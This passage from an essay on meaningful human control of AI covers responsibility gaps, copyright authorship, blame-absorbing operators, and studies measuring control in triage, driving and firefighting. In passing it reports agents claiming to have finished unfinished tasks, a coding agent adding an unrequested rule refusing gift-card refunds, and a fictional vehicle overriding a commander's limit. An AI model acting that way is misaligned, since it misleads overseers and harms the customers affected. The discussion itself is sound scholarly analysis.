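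The manager of Mara's shop could have written in the agenda that the agent should reduce fraud, but never by refusing money the shop owes. The agent would be allowed to change how the program scores suspicious claims but not which payment methods qualify for a refund. The manager would include consumer law and the wish to keep honest customers, and would tell the agent to stop and ask before adding any rule that refuses a whole group of customers. An agent that followed that instruction would have asked about gift cards even if the manager had never thought of them.

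Such an agenda will still have gaps. For example, the research lead may tell her agent to decline unsolicited press requests, and then an old collaborator sends one as a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore wanted her to inspect the agent's actions, look for patterns across many of them and revise the agenda before the next run. The records have to be manageable, because no one can read a million justifications. Baum and colleagues admitted that this work takes time, which her employer must allow for, and that written agendas and regular inspections could become a show of control with little effect on the agent.

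Cao wants people to be free to form their reasons along the way, whereas Baum and colleagues want reasons in place before the agent starts. Revising the agenda mostly reconciles the two, because the person's reasons can develop between runs. But a revision comes too late for customers the shop has already refused. The instructions to stop and ask are therefore especially valuable, because they let a person form a view while it can still change the result.

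Baum and colleagues also put less emphasis on blame. Following Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, they described the main task as closing a "control gap", which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. People usually look for someone to blame after the harm, but they can close a control gap beforehand by improving the agenda, restricting the agent or deciding not to use it. Baum and colleagues cited tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and concluded that organisations should put off using agents for high-risk work until the agents can meet the requirements of this kind of oversight.

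If harm happens anyway, the person who delegated the work owes an explanation to those affected, even if that person did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues called this strict moral answerability. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. If the research lead can show that her agenda was adequate, it would be unfair to blame her, but the colleague whose work leaked is still entitled to an explanation. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people are not answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author, replied that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could take precautions against that type of harm.

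This only partly closes the responsibility gap. Matthias and Sparrow worried about whom we can fairly blame or punish, and a duty to explain doesn't settle that, but it does give the shop's customers someone to ask. On this account, they would first ask the manager, who decided to use an agent on refunds, rather than Mara, who reviewed one change. If the agent had ignored a clear instruction, the company that sells it would owe them an explanation too. Baum and colleagues held that each would be fully answerable, so neither could give half an explanation and refer customers to the other for the rest.

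### Who counts as the author

American copyright law has its own test of control over generated work. Copyright can protect generated output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). The report itself, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), found that prompts alone do not give users enough control to meet that test with the technology then generally available, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

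Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's own example, an image of a cat in a robe. The image contained what the prompt asked for, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or the human hand that also appeared. In the Office's view, revising the prompt many times makes no difference, because the user still ends up accepting the system's interpretation. Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives the Office's term for this, "authorship by adoption", and compares it to claiming copyright in something one has found. But Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) noted that the Office expected some images to qualify for copyright if the user selects regions and regenerates them with new prompts.

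Under this test, Nadia may have no better claim to her letter than Owen has to his, since she too only told the AI what to write. She would have a stronger claim to any sentences she had written herself. A person can meet Cao's standard because their reasons shaped the work, yet fail the Office's because they did not determine the words. Cao drew no conclusions about copyright.

The courts have settled only the easier case. Stephen Thaler applied to register an image with his AI system as its sole author and conceded that no human had contributed creative input. He lost in two federal courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026*). In the harder case, Jason Allen made the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, entering revisions and prompts at least 624 times by his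 own account (Reed Smith, 2025), and then edited the result. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. He compares Midjourney to a camera (Mondaq, *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*), and photographers can hold copyright. The case was still before a federal court in Colorado in July 2026 (Romano Law, *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*, 2026).

In *Prompting Progress*, the legal scholar Edward Lee rejects the Office's whole approach, arguing that nothing in the Copyright Act or Supreme Court precedent requires authors to predict the finished work or to keep randomness out of the process. Even if Lee is right, the number of prompts is weak evidence of authorship. Allen may have used his 624 prompts to develop and pursue an idea, or he may have kept trying until he saw something he liked. As Cao pointed out, a person can revise a prompt many times while only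 reacting to what the system supplies.

Whatever the court decides, authorship and responsibility do not always go together. Authorship depends on what a person contributed to the work, but someone can be responsible for its effects just by releasing it. A person who finds a libellous leaflet and posts copies through every door on the street did not write it, but is responsible for spreading the libel. Similarly, "authorship by adoption" may fail as a claim to copyright and still be a good reason to hold someone responsible, provided they had a fair chance to check what they adopted. An author may also not be responsible for what goes wrong. If the finance department had wrongly told Nadia that the shop could pay automatically, the broken promise would be the department's fault, however much of the letter was her own.

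Cao worried that people who use AI get blamed for the harm it causes but get only part of the credit for good results. Some of this imbalance seems fair, since releasing a text takes much less work than creating it. But in practice, people may not separate credit from blame. Cao cited a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues, which found that the more help a writer had, the less authorship and responsibility people attributed to the writer. If Owen thinks the same way, he may feel that the letter's mistakes are not really his, although he was the last person who could have corrected them.

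## Is human control the right demand?

Suppose the manager of Mara's shop promises customers that refunds will stay under meaningful human control. A sceptic could object that the promise is too vague to hold the shop to, or that it sets Mara up to take the blame. They could also object that her approval might make the refunds worse, or might depend on skills she is losing. Some of these objections count against the idea of meaningful human control, and others only against organisations that claim to have it.

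### Too many meanings

"Human" and "control" can each mean several things. The "human" may be the engineer who reviews the code, the company that built the agent, the customer waiting for a refund or the legislature that wrote the consumer law. "Control" may cover the data a system learned from, the information it receives or the decisions it produces. A shop could give its engineers a lot of control over refunds while leaving its customers no way to contest a refusal.

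People also want control for different purposes. If the purpose is safety, the shop should put a person wherever that person prevents the most mistakes, which may be nowhere. If it is responsibility, somebody has to be clearly answerable, even if they prevent few mistakes. If it is dignity, a customer accused of fraud may deserve a human decision even when a program would decide more accurately. Davidovic (2025) argued in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that humans can control AI-enabled weapons in various ways, and that policies need a careful taxonomy of these ways before they can reduce the risks.

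The ambiguity affects which systems are allowed. Some definitions require a person to oversee a weapon while it operates. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) called these "bans in disguise", because a weapon that nobody can guide after launch could never meet them, however carefully its users had limited it beforehand. A state that supports "meaningful human control" may think it is regulating such weapons when it is prohibiting them.

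Defenders of the phrase, including Article 36, reply that they left it open for states to define. Roff and Moyes (2016) agreed but also began to specify what the phrase requires. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, they listed predictable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, time for a person to intervene, and accountability.

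Governments have since preferred other terms to "meaningful human control". Wood reported that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. Article 36 had already objected that "appropriate" would be no clearer than "meaningful".

The slogan is vague, but the tracking and tracing conditions are less so, because they specify what a system must respond to and who must understand it. A better definition does less to resolve the conflict between purposes, but that conflict becomes serious mainly when one person has to serve all the purposes at once. At the shop, Tomas's tests could prevent most mistakes, the manager could answer for the refund policy, and an employee could hear appeals from customers accused of fraud. It would be a mistake for the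 shop to arrange its controls so that Mara had to do all three by approving pull requests.

### The person who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for events they had little power to control.

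In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepted that the operators had made the accident worse, but added that the plant's designers had given them misleading information and that its managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing about problems with clogged filters.

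The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation passed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing these sensors on other aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

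Elish found part of the explanation in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the equipment has still met its specification, so only the pilot can have malfunctioned. An approval rule can have the same effect in an office. If the shop's procedure says that the engineer decides which of the agent's proposed changes go live, every bad change that goes live is by definition the engineer's mistake.

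Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish noted that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when people want an explanation before anyone has investigated.

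These cases support the demand for meaningful human control, because the operators did not have it. They lacked the understanding that tracing requires and the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues called epistemic access, so on either account it would be wrong to treat them as the people in control. Elish's objection therefore applies to organisations that give someone the title of controller without the means to control anything. However, the philosophical conditions will not protect Mara if her employer and the newspapers judge her only by her name on the approval.

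*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by public policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human overseer reassures people. In 2025, Green made a similar point about the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quoted him as saying that they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

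In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argued that work on "responsible AI" largely concentrates on whether a system complies with the law, and so risks neglecting the ethical question of what the system does to people. An army could follow every rule about human control and still make war more likely or more violent.

Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This keeps much of the demand for human control but changes when it applies. A government that first buys a system and then looks for someone to supervise it will be tempted to accept whatever supervision it can get. If it has to show beforehand that people can control the system and it can't, that is a reason not to buy it. Sparrow reached the same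 conclusion about autonomous weapons when he found nobody who could fairly be held responsible for what they do.

Green's objection partly counts against the concept. Tracking and tracing can show that a system is under control, but not that anyone ought to use it, as the commander's unlawful attack illustrated. People who treat control as the main ethical test may stop asking whether the task is worth doing.

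### When a person makes the result worse

Many policies assume that a person and a machine together will decide better than either would alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested this. Combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Working together tended to help when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better.

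The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the average result is a poor guide to current systems. The finding that results depended on the relative skill of the human and the AI matters more, because AI has improved greatly since then. If that pattern has held, a human approver now reduces accuracy in more kinds of work than before. A later experiment, in which an automated check did better than human approvers, is consistent with this.

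A person can improve on the AI's decisions only if they can tell which of its answers are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every answer adds nothing, and one who rejects good answers as often as bad ones does harm. Green cited evidence that officials who overrule algorithms can make the outcome worse.

This is a strong objection to putting a human in the loop by default. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required a person to approve each decision, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argued that more automation can sometimes increase human control. If Tomas's tests catch more bad refund rules than Mara does, the shop can rely on the tests and give her other work. The objection is stronger against anyone who insists that a human decide just before each action, as O'Connell and Asaro did for weapons. They would have to accept some extra mistakes or show that dignity or responsibility justifies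 them.

Such experiments can also score accuracy only when researchers know the right answer in advance. The rule against gift cards could have scored well while ignoring a reason that nobody had included in the measure. A person who knows the customers may notice such a reason even if they score worse than the AI on every case with an agreed answer. This supports having people decide what counts as a good result more than it supports having them check every case.

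### Skills that fade with disuse

The two junior pilots of Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, watching the automation more than flying by hand. Elish noted suggestions that they had lost, or never fully developed, the skill that would have saved them. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) used this problem to object that theories of meaningful human control assume a person can always take over, even though using the system can erode that ability.

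They distinguished two things that a person may lose. Attention, or "state bandwidth", varies over minutes or hours and recovers when the flow of information slows down. People build underlying competence, or "structural capacity", through practice and lose it through weeks or years of disuse. A break may restore Mara's attention, but it won't restore her ability to read unfamiliar code, which she has hardly done for two years. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but the pilot of a stalling aircraft has no time to relearn anything.

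Most researchers already accept that unused skills decline. Margondai and colleagues also predicted a "surrender threshold", meaning that as a person delegates more, their performance without AI stays fairly stable up to some point and then drops sharply. On an ordinary account of skill decay, it should fall gradually. To test this, researchers would have to follow people over time and regularly make them work without assistance. A steady decline across the whole range would refute the threshold prediction. Researchers would also have to analyse each person separately, because people who reach their thresholds at different times can produce a smooth group average even if each declines suddenly.

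Nobody has yet run that test. The evidence Margondai and colleagues cited supports the weaker claim that skills fade. In one study, after doctors had routinely used AI for several months, they found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. In another, people who had written essays with a language model remembered their own text less well and still did worse when they had to write unaided. Several of the studies are correlational, so causation could run the other way. Margondai and colleagues described the evidence as "convergent rather than conclusive".

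Margondai and colleagues also addressed an old counterargument. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar worries about printing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues replied that a calculator took over one limited task and left people to judge what to do with the answer, whereas AI can take over the judgement too. This seems right about draft-and-approve work, where the person's remaining task is to judge the draft and the AI will often offer to do that as well.

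The best reply to their main objection is that the tracing condition requires somebody who understands the system, so it does not assume that skills last. If Tomas gradually stops understanding the payment code, the shop no longer meets the condition. An organisation makes that assumption when it trains its reviewers once and never tests them again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's pilot had a duty to check before take-off that the collision avoidance system would work as expected, and it is a small step to say that pilots, or their airlines, should check the pilots' own skills too.

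Margondai and colleagues did add to the theory a rule for responsibility when a person takes over from AI. The person becomes fully responsible only if the system has restored their capacity to decide. Otherwise, they still share responsibility with those who developed, deployed and authorised the system. Under this rule, a person who suddenly has to take over would not become a moral crumple zone. But the rule depends on measuring the person's capacity to decide, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

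Taken alone, the rule might also excuse people who carelessly let their skills lapse. Tracing would assign some responsibility to Mara if she had refused practice sessions, and to the shop if it had never given her time to practise.

### Command instead of control

Some critics would keep the aim but replace the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) defined meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. They argued that such oversight suits military robots badly because links are vulnerable and battles move fast, the same reasons Sparrow doubted that armies would keep human approval.

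Their alternative comes from "mission command", a practice that goes back to the Prussian army and that most Western militaries now claim to follow. A commander explains an operation's purpose, general method and intended result. Subordinates work out the details and may adapt when circumstances change, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines the same kind of orders. The philosopher Kate Devitt had earlier used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a somewhat different idea, in which people specify in advance what a system may do in a range of situations, as patients do when they leave instructions for their future medical care.

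Hepworth and colleagues illustrated their version with a fictional battle. A soldier needs urgent surgery and no aircraft can reach him, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden track through trees. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and continues without sending a recommendation. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of the decision partway through and approves it, and the soldier arrives safely.

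The story shows how someone can direct a machine without supervising each movement. But the soldier survived, so no one had to settle who was responsible for the vehicle's decision. The vehicle exceeded a limit the commander had set, on the ground that the overall intent was to save the soldier's life. If he had died on the detour, the commander could have said that the vehicle broke the order, and its designers could have said that it followed the intent. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit accountable as a whole, through its existing rules and chain of command. They also argued that talk of a responsibility gap is mistaken, because there is always a chain of human decisions behind the deployment of a weapon. But this does not answer Matthias, who doubted that anyone in such a chain had enough control to be fairly blamed.

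Meaningful human command is a useful alternative to direct supervision, but it differs less from the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because a vehicle that adapts its route to the commander's purpose is tracking the commander's reasons, as that theory requires. Wood, who defended the older term "meaningful human control", argued that people can control a weapon they cannot reach after launch if they limit its targets, area and use beforehand. He distinguished systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. In his example, a thermostat extends his will when it keeps his office at the temperature he chose, even though he does not operate the heating.

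Wood also used the thermostat to criticise the tracking condition. Suppose a colleague who becomes ill in the cold comes to a meeting, and a smart thermostat lowers the temperature because Wood is wearing a thick sweater. The thermostat fails to respond to a moral reason for keeping the room warm. In Wood's view, he still controls the thermostat and is at fault for forgetting about his colleague. This is a good argument that a person can be in control and still act badly. But if Wood had no way of knowing that the thermostat would react to his sweater, it is much less clear that he controlled what happened. The gift card rule is closer to this second case, because the manager asked for less fraud and nobody at the shop knew how the agent would achieve it.

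### Whose control, and at what level

The second proposal redefines control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues' *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines people as being in control if they can set goals they have a realistic chance of reaching and then reliably reach them. The goals must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise. This definition shifts attention from the machine to what people want to achieve. For example, a farmer with a great harvest still won't reach the goal of having enough to eat if they cannot cook.

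Chin and colleagues gave four requirements for control in this sense. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop in which they observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of an organisation's different parts must also fit together well enough.

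On this account, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Mara may lose control of the individual lines of code while the shop keeps control of its refund policy, provided somebody notices bad rules and can reverse them quickly. The shop can also lose control of the policy even though someone carefully reviews each change, if those reviews miss a gradual drift towards refusing refunds. And even when the shop firmly controls its refunds, a customer may have no control over getting their money back.

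People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts and research journals that receive floods of AI-generated evidence and submissions. Judges may become less able to reach their own goals because they have too much to examine. Similarly, if the number of pull requests doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, Mara may lose control of the code even though each change is as good as before and she can still reject any of them.

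This answers the complaint about ambiguity better than a new slogan would, because anyone who claims that "humans are in control" has to specify which humans and which goals. It does not settle who should answer for harm. The definition covers companies, and AI systems too if they pursue goals consistently enough, so a company could fully control its refunds even if no employee understood them. The tracing condition would still require someone who did. A shop that adopted both standards would have to check whether it was reaching its goals and name someone who understood how, and the second task could well be harder.

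## How is control designed and measured?

A shop that wants its refunds under meaningful human control needs features it can build into its work and ways to check that they are there. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to derive such features from the tracking and tracing conditions. They described four properties that a system, including the people in it, should have. In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four is not under meaningful human control, though having all four does not guarantee it. Each property comes in degrees.

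One of their examples is a company that uses AI for its first round of hiring. Applicants record video answers to set questions. The AI rates their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice as signs of traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual performance reviews. The company chooses a pass mark, and the software lists everyone who reaches it. Nobody explains the scores to the applicants or to the company. The company saves money on screening and expects the AI to be less biased than its staff.

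### Four properties to build for

The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain, the stated set of situations in which a system can operate and morally ought to. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself, and outside those conditions the driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added a moral limit to the technical one. A hammer can serve as a weapon but ought to be used on nails. This is obvious for a hammer, but for a hiring system people have to work out the moral limit and write it down. The employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants may want a say in how they present themselves.

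The designers must then keep the AI within the domain. Some limits are easy to build in, such as geofencing, which keeps a drone out of a forbidden area, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot from pushing an aircraft beyond its limits. Moral limits are harder to build in, because people disagree about them and cannot easily express them in numbers. People therefore need to recognise when the system is near the edge of its domain, and they must be free to decide that some jobs are unsuitable for AI.

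The people and the AI also need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and the reasons that matter. A car is in danger if the driver thinks the automation is still steering after it has handed back control. In hiring, competence is the difficult concept. "Teamwork" may mean different things to the employer, to the applicants and in the AI's training data, and the scores will not show these differences.

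The third property concerns the balance between what people can do, what they may do and what they must answer for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took it from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others on people who share control with machines:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. The hiring manager has the final say on every applicant, but a manager who signs off the AI's list without assessing anyone has more authority than ability.

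Finally, human decisions must be linked to what the system does. The forward link requires anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system to know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if the AI carries it out. The backward link lets others start from an outcome and easily find the human decisions that led to it. For a rejected applicant, these might include setting the pass mark and training the AI on past reviews. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, since a person can understand a system well without leaving any record that connects them to a particular result.

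### Scoring the refund change

The shop does badly on all four properties, though not equally badly.

| Property | What the shop had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | The agent could edit the refund code, but nobody had written down which refunds it must leave alone. | Missing |
| Compatible representations | The new code treated gift cards as a sign of fraud. Mara thought the change affected only fraudulent claims. | Poor |
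| Ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility | Mara could reject any change, but she spent two minutes on this one and skimmed it. | Wrong way round |
| Links between decisions and effects | The shop's records name Mara as the approver, but nobody knowingly decided to refuse these customers. | Backward link weak, forward link missing |

Tomas's tests would have improved the first result, because they turn the refund policy into limits on what the agent's code can do.

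Mara had full authority over the change but little ability to judge it, so holding her fully responsible would reverse the order. The shop could increase her ability by giving her more time, smaller changes and some training in how refunds work. It could also limit her authority and responsibility to what she can judge. For example, she might approve the quality of the code while the manager approves any rule about who gets a refund. The second option is probably cheaper, and it puts the decision about customers with someone who knows the policy.

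The backward link is weaker than it looks. Anyone at the shop can find Mara's name on the change within seconds, but the record shows only that she clicked. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* recommends that researchers who work with AI keep a short log of what changed and why, which is easier to follow than a complete record of every version. An entry recording that the agent had added a rule against gift cards without being asked would have helped with both links. Mara would have seen what she was deciding, and the shop could later have seen where the rule came from.

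### Why people make poor backups

The third property depends on what people can do when they supervise a machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to monitor a system installed because it does the job better than the operator, and has to take over when it fails, in unusual conditions and with little recent practice. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for much more than half an hour.

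People who watch instead of acting also tend to lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A driver who has been steering knows about the motorcyclist beside the car, but one who suddenly takes over may have to look first.

Most driving automation on sale still depends on such takeovers. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise it constantly. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explained in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that drivers with too little to do become less vigilant and react more slowly. Automation can also weaken their sense of agency, the feeling that they are causing what happens, and people without that feeling are less willing to accept responsibility. A takeover therefore requires attention, knowledge and skill that the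 driver may lack at that moment.

Mara is better off than the driver because she can spend an afternoon reading without causing a crash. But Bainbridge's irony about monitoring also applies to her, since she has to check the work of an agent that the shop uses because it works faster than she does.

Researchers have measured situation awareness for decades. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility for civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, treats it as a requirement for moral responsibility and names three established measures. In SART, people rate their own awareness. In SAGAT, researchers pause a simulation at random moments and ask questions with known answers. In SPAM, they ask the questions while the task continues and time the replies. Military organisations could use these measures before deployment to find out whether operators will know enough to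 be morally responsible for their decisions.

### Dividing the decisions

Designers can change who decides what, instead of asking people to supervise everything. Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson developed team design patterns for this, which are reusable descriptions of how people and AI agents divide a job. Each pattern has a simple diagram and a list of requirements, advantages and drawbacks. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* applies the patterns to moral decisions. In its diagrams, round figures are people and rectangular ones are agents. The figures lift red blocks for moral tasks and blue blocks for other tasks. A heart shows that a figure has a model of moral values. An agent with half a heart can recognise a moral decision but cannot make it.

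In van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, seven health professionals in the Netherlands tried three patterns in a simulated pandemic. They had to send patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each participant first worked alone and then used the patterns in the same order:

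- **Decision support.** The agent gave advice and the person made every decision.
- **Dynamic task allocation.** The agent passed the morally difficult cases to the person and handled the rest. The person could change this division.
- **Supervised autonomy.** The agent made every decision, using the person's earlier answers to a questionnaire about values. The person watched and could not overrule it.

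Most participants felt most in control with decision support. But when the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many changed their minds. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise whom the researchers had asked to sort the patients.

Under supervised autonomy, the participants felt least in control and least responsible, and none felt that stating their preferences about patients was a way of exercising control. Yet those preferences could outweigh how ill a patient was. The agent gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each preference the participant had stated about age, profession, gender and family. A patient who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care if a bed was free. A patient with average symptoms who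 fitted all four preferences therefore scored 3 and qualified, while a severely ill patient who fitted none scored 2 and did not.

Participants liked that dynamic task allocation let them work faster and take cases back from the agent. But most struggled to keep track, because each bed the agent filled was no longer available to them, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own.

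The agents also explained their advice and decisions. Afterwards, participants called the explanations useful, but they had rarely read them during the task. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. The study cannot show which pattern is best, because it had only seven participants and they all used the patterns in the same order. Practice or tiredness could therefore account for some of the differences.

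In a later triage experiment, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) measured three components of control. Subjective control is whether people feel in control. Researchers can assess it by showing people key moments afterwards and asking whether they had enough time and information. Normative control is whether the team's decisions follow the official guidelines, as judged by a supervisor or an expert. Moral control is whether the decisions fit the person's own values. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) had proposed similar measures so that designers could find moral failures in the laboratory before anyone used a system in the field.

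Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the guidelines more closely when the agent only advised them, or when they assigned it some of the patients, than when it did all the triage on their instructions. But they reported a lower moral burden when the agent did all the triage. People may welcome an arrangement that gives them less control, especially when the decisions are painful. Van den Bosch and colleagues warned that following the guidelines is only weak evidence of control, because a team can do so by coincidence. Owen's letter likewise made the right promise only by luck.

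### Felt control and measured control

A driving experiment published in May 2026 tested whether people's feelings of control match their behaviour. George and colleagues had 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers, steer a simulated car in a virtual reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, and the drivers repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane. In every automated drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene.

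The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation. With shared control, both applied force to the wheel, so the driver could feel which way the automation was steering and push against it. With traded control, only one of them steered at a time. When the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, the automation stopped steering completely. It gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second. Each participant completed one manual drive and then four drives in each mode, in random order. Each drive lasted less than two minutes.

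After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" and others about understanding, responsibility and trust. Five corresponded to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' second, third and fourth properties. George and colleagues left out the first property because the two modes had the same design domain. They also recorded how quickly drivers reacted to the failure, how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other, how close the car came to the motorcyclist and several other features of the driving. At the end, participants described their experiences in writing.

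Participants drove better with shared control, reacting sooner, keeping a larger safety margin and using less force. They also gave it higher ratings for control and for understanding and working with the car, although the comparison of ratings was exploratory.

George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between the ratings and the behaviour but confirmed only one: the harder a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Yet the car had no understanding of any driver, since it followed a route that the researchers had recorded in advance and did not adapt. They concluded that designers might create a feeling of mutual understanding just by adjusting the steering. Pleasant summaries from a coding agent could create the same feeling, even if the agent has not understood the user.

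Contrary to the researchers' prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent, though this fits poorly with the comparison between the modes, where shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. Alternatively, drivers who react late have to turn the wheel further, and larger corrections may feel more like being in control. The result may also be due to chance. If none of the 15 predicted links existed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. The confirmed link is much less likely to be due to chance.

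Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, and neither behavioural measure that the researchers had expected to predict this feeling did so. Telling participants beforehand that they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel it, even though the system's faults may have limited what they could do. Such drivers would have the awareness that the forward link requires but could still lack the ability that the third property requires. An employer could easily produce the same feeling in reviewers, so a survey showing that they feel responsible is weak evidence that they have control. George and colleagues stressed that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control are met.

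### Lessons from a firefighting robot

George and colleagues took the idea of combining people's reports with records of their behaviour from research on firefighting robots. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked five experts how to measure control over a robot that searches burning buildings. The robot would make routine decisions itself and pass morally sensitive ones to a human operator. It might wrongly treat a sensitive decision as routine, and the operator would then have to notice and take the decision back. Each time the operator does so is a hit, and each failure to do so is a miss:

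hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Two of the experts thought needless interventions mattered much less than misses. That may be right for judging whether an operator keeps control of a robot, but an office could not rely on the hit rate alone. If Mara rejected every pull request, she would have a perfect hit rate, but the shop would never change its code.

The experts also wanted to know the reason each time an operator missed a decision, since the solution could be a better robot if it was sending too many messages, or training if the operator was inexperienced.

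Most of the experts also saw value in an existing method, the cascade approach, which scores how well a system's behaviour can be traced to a person. Verhagen and colleagues suggested adapting it to include objective tests. An evaluator rates four aspects on a six-point scale, and no aspect can end up with a higher score than the one before it:

1. Take the higher of the scores for how much operational control the person and the machine exercise.
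2. Lower the result, if necessary, to the score for the person's involvement.
3. Lower it again, if necessary, to the person's score for understanding the machine or for interacting with it, whichever is worse.
4. Lower it once more, if necessary, to the score for how well the person understands their own moral responsibility.

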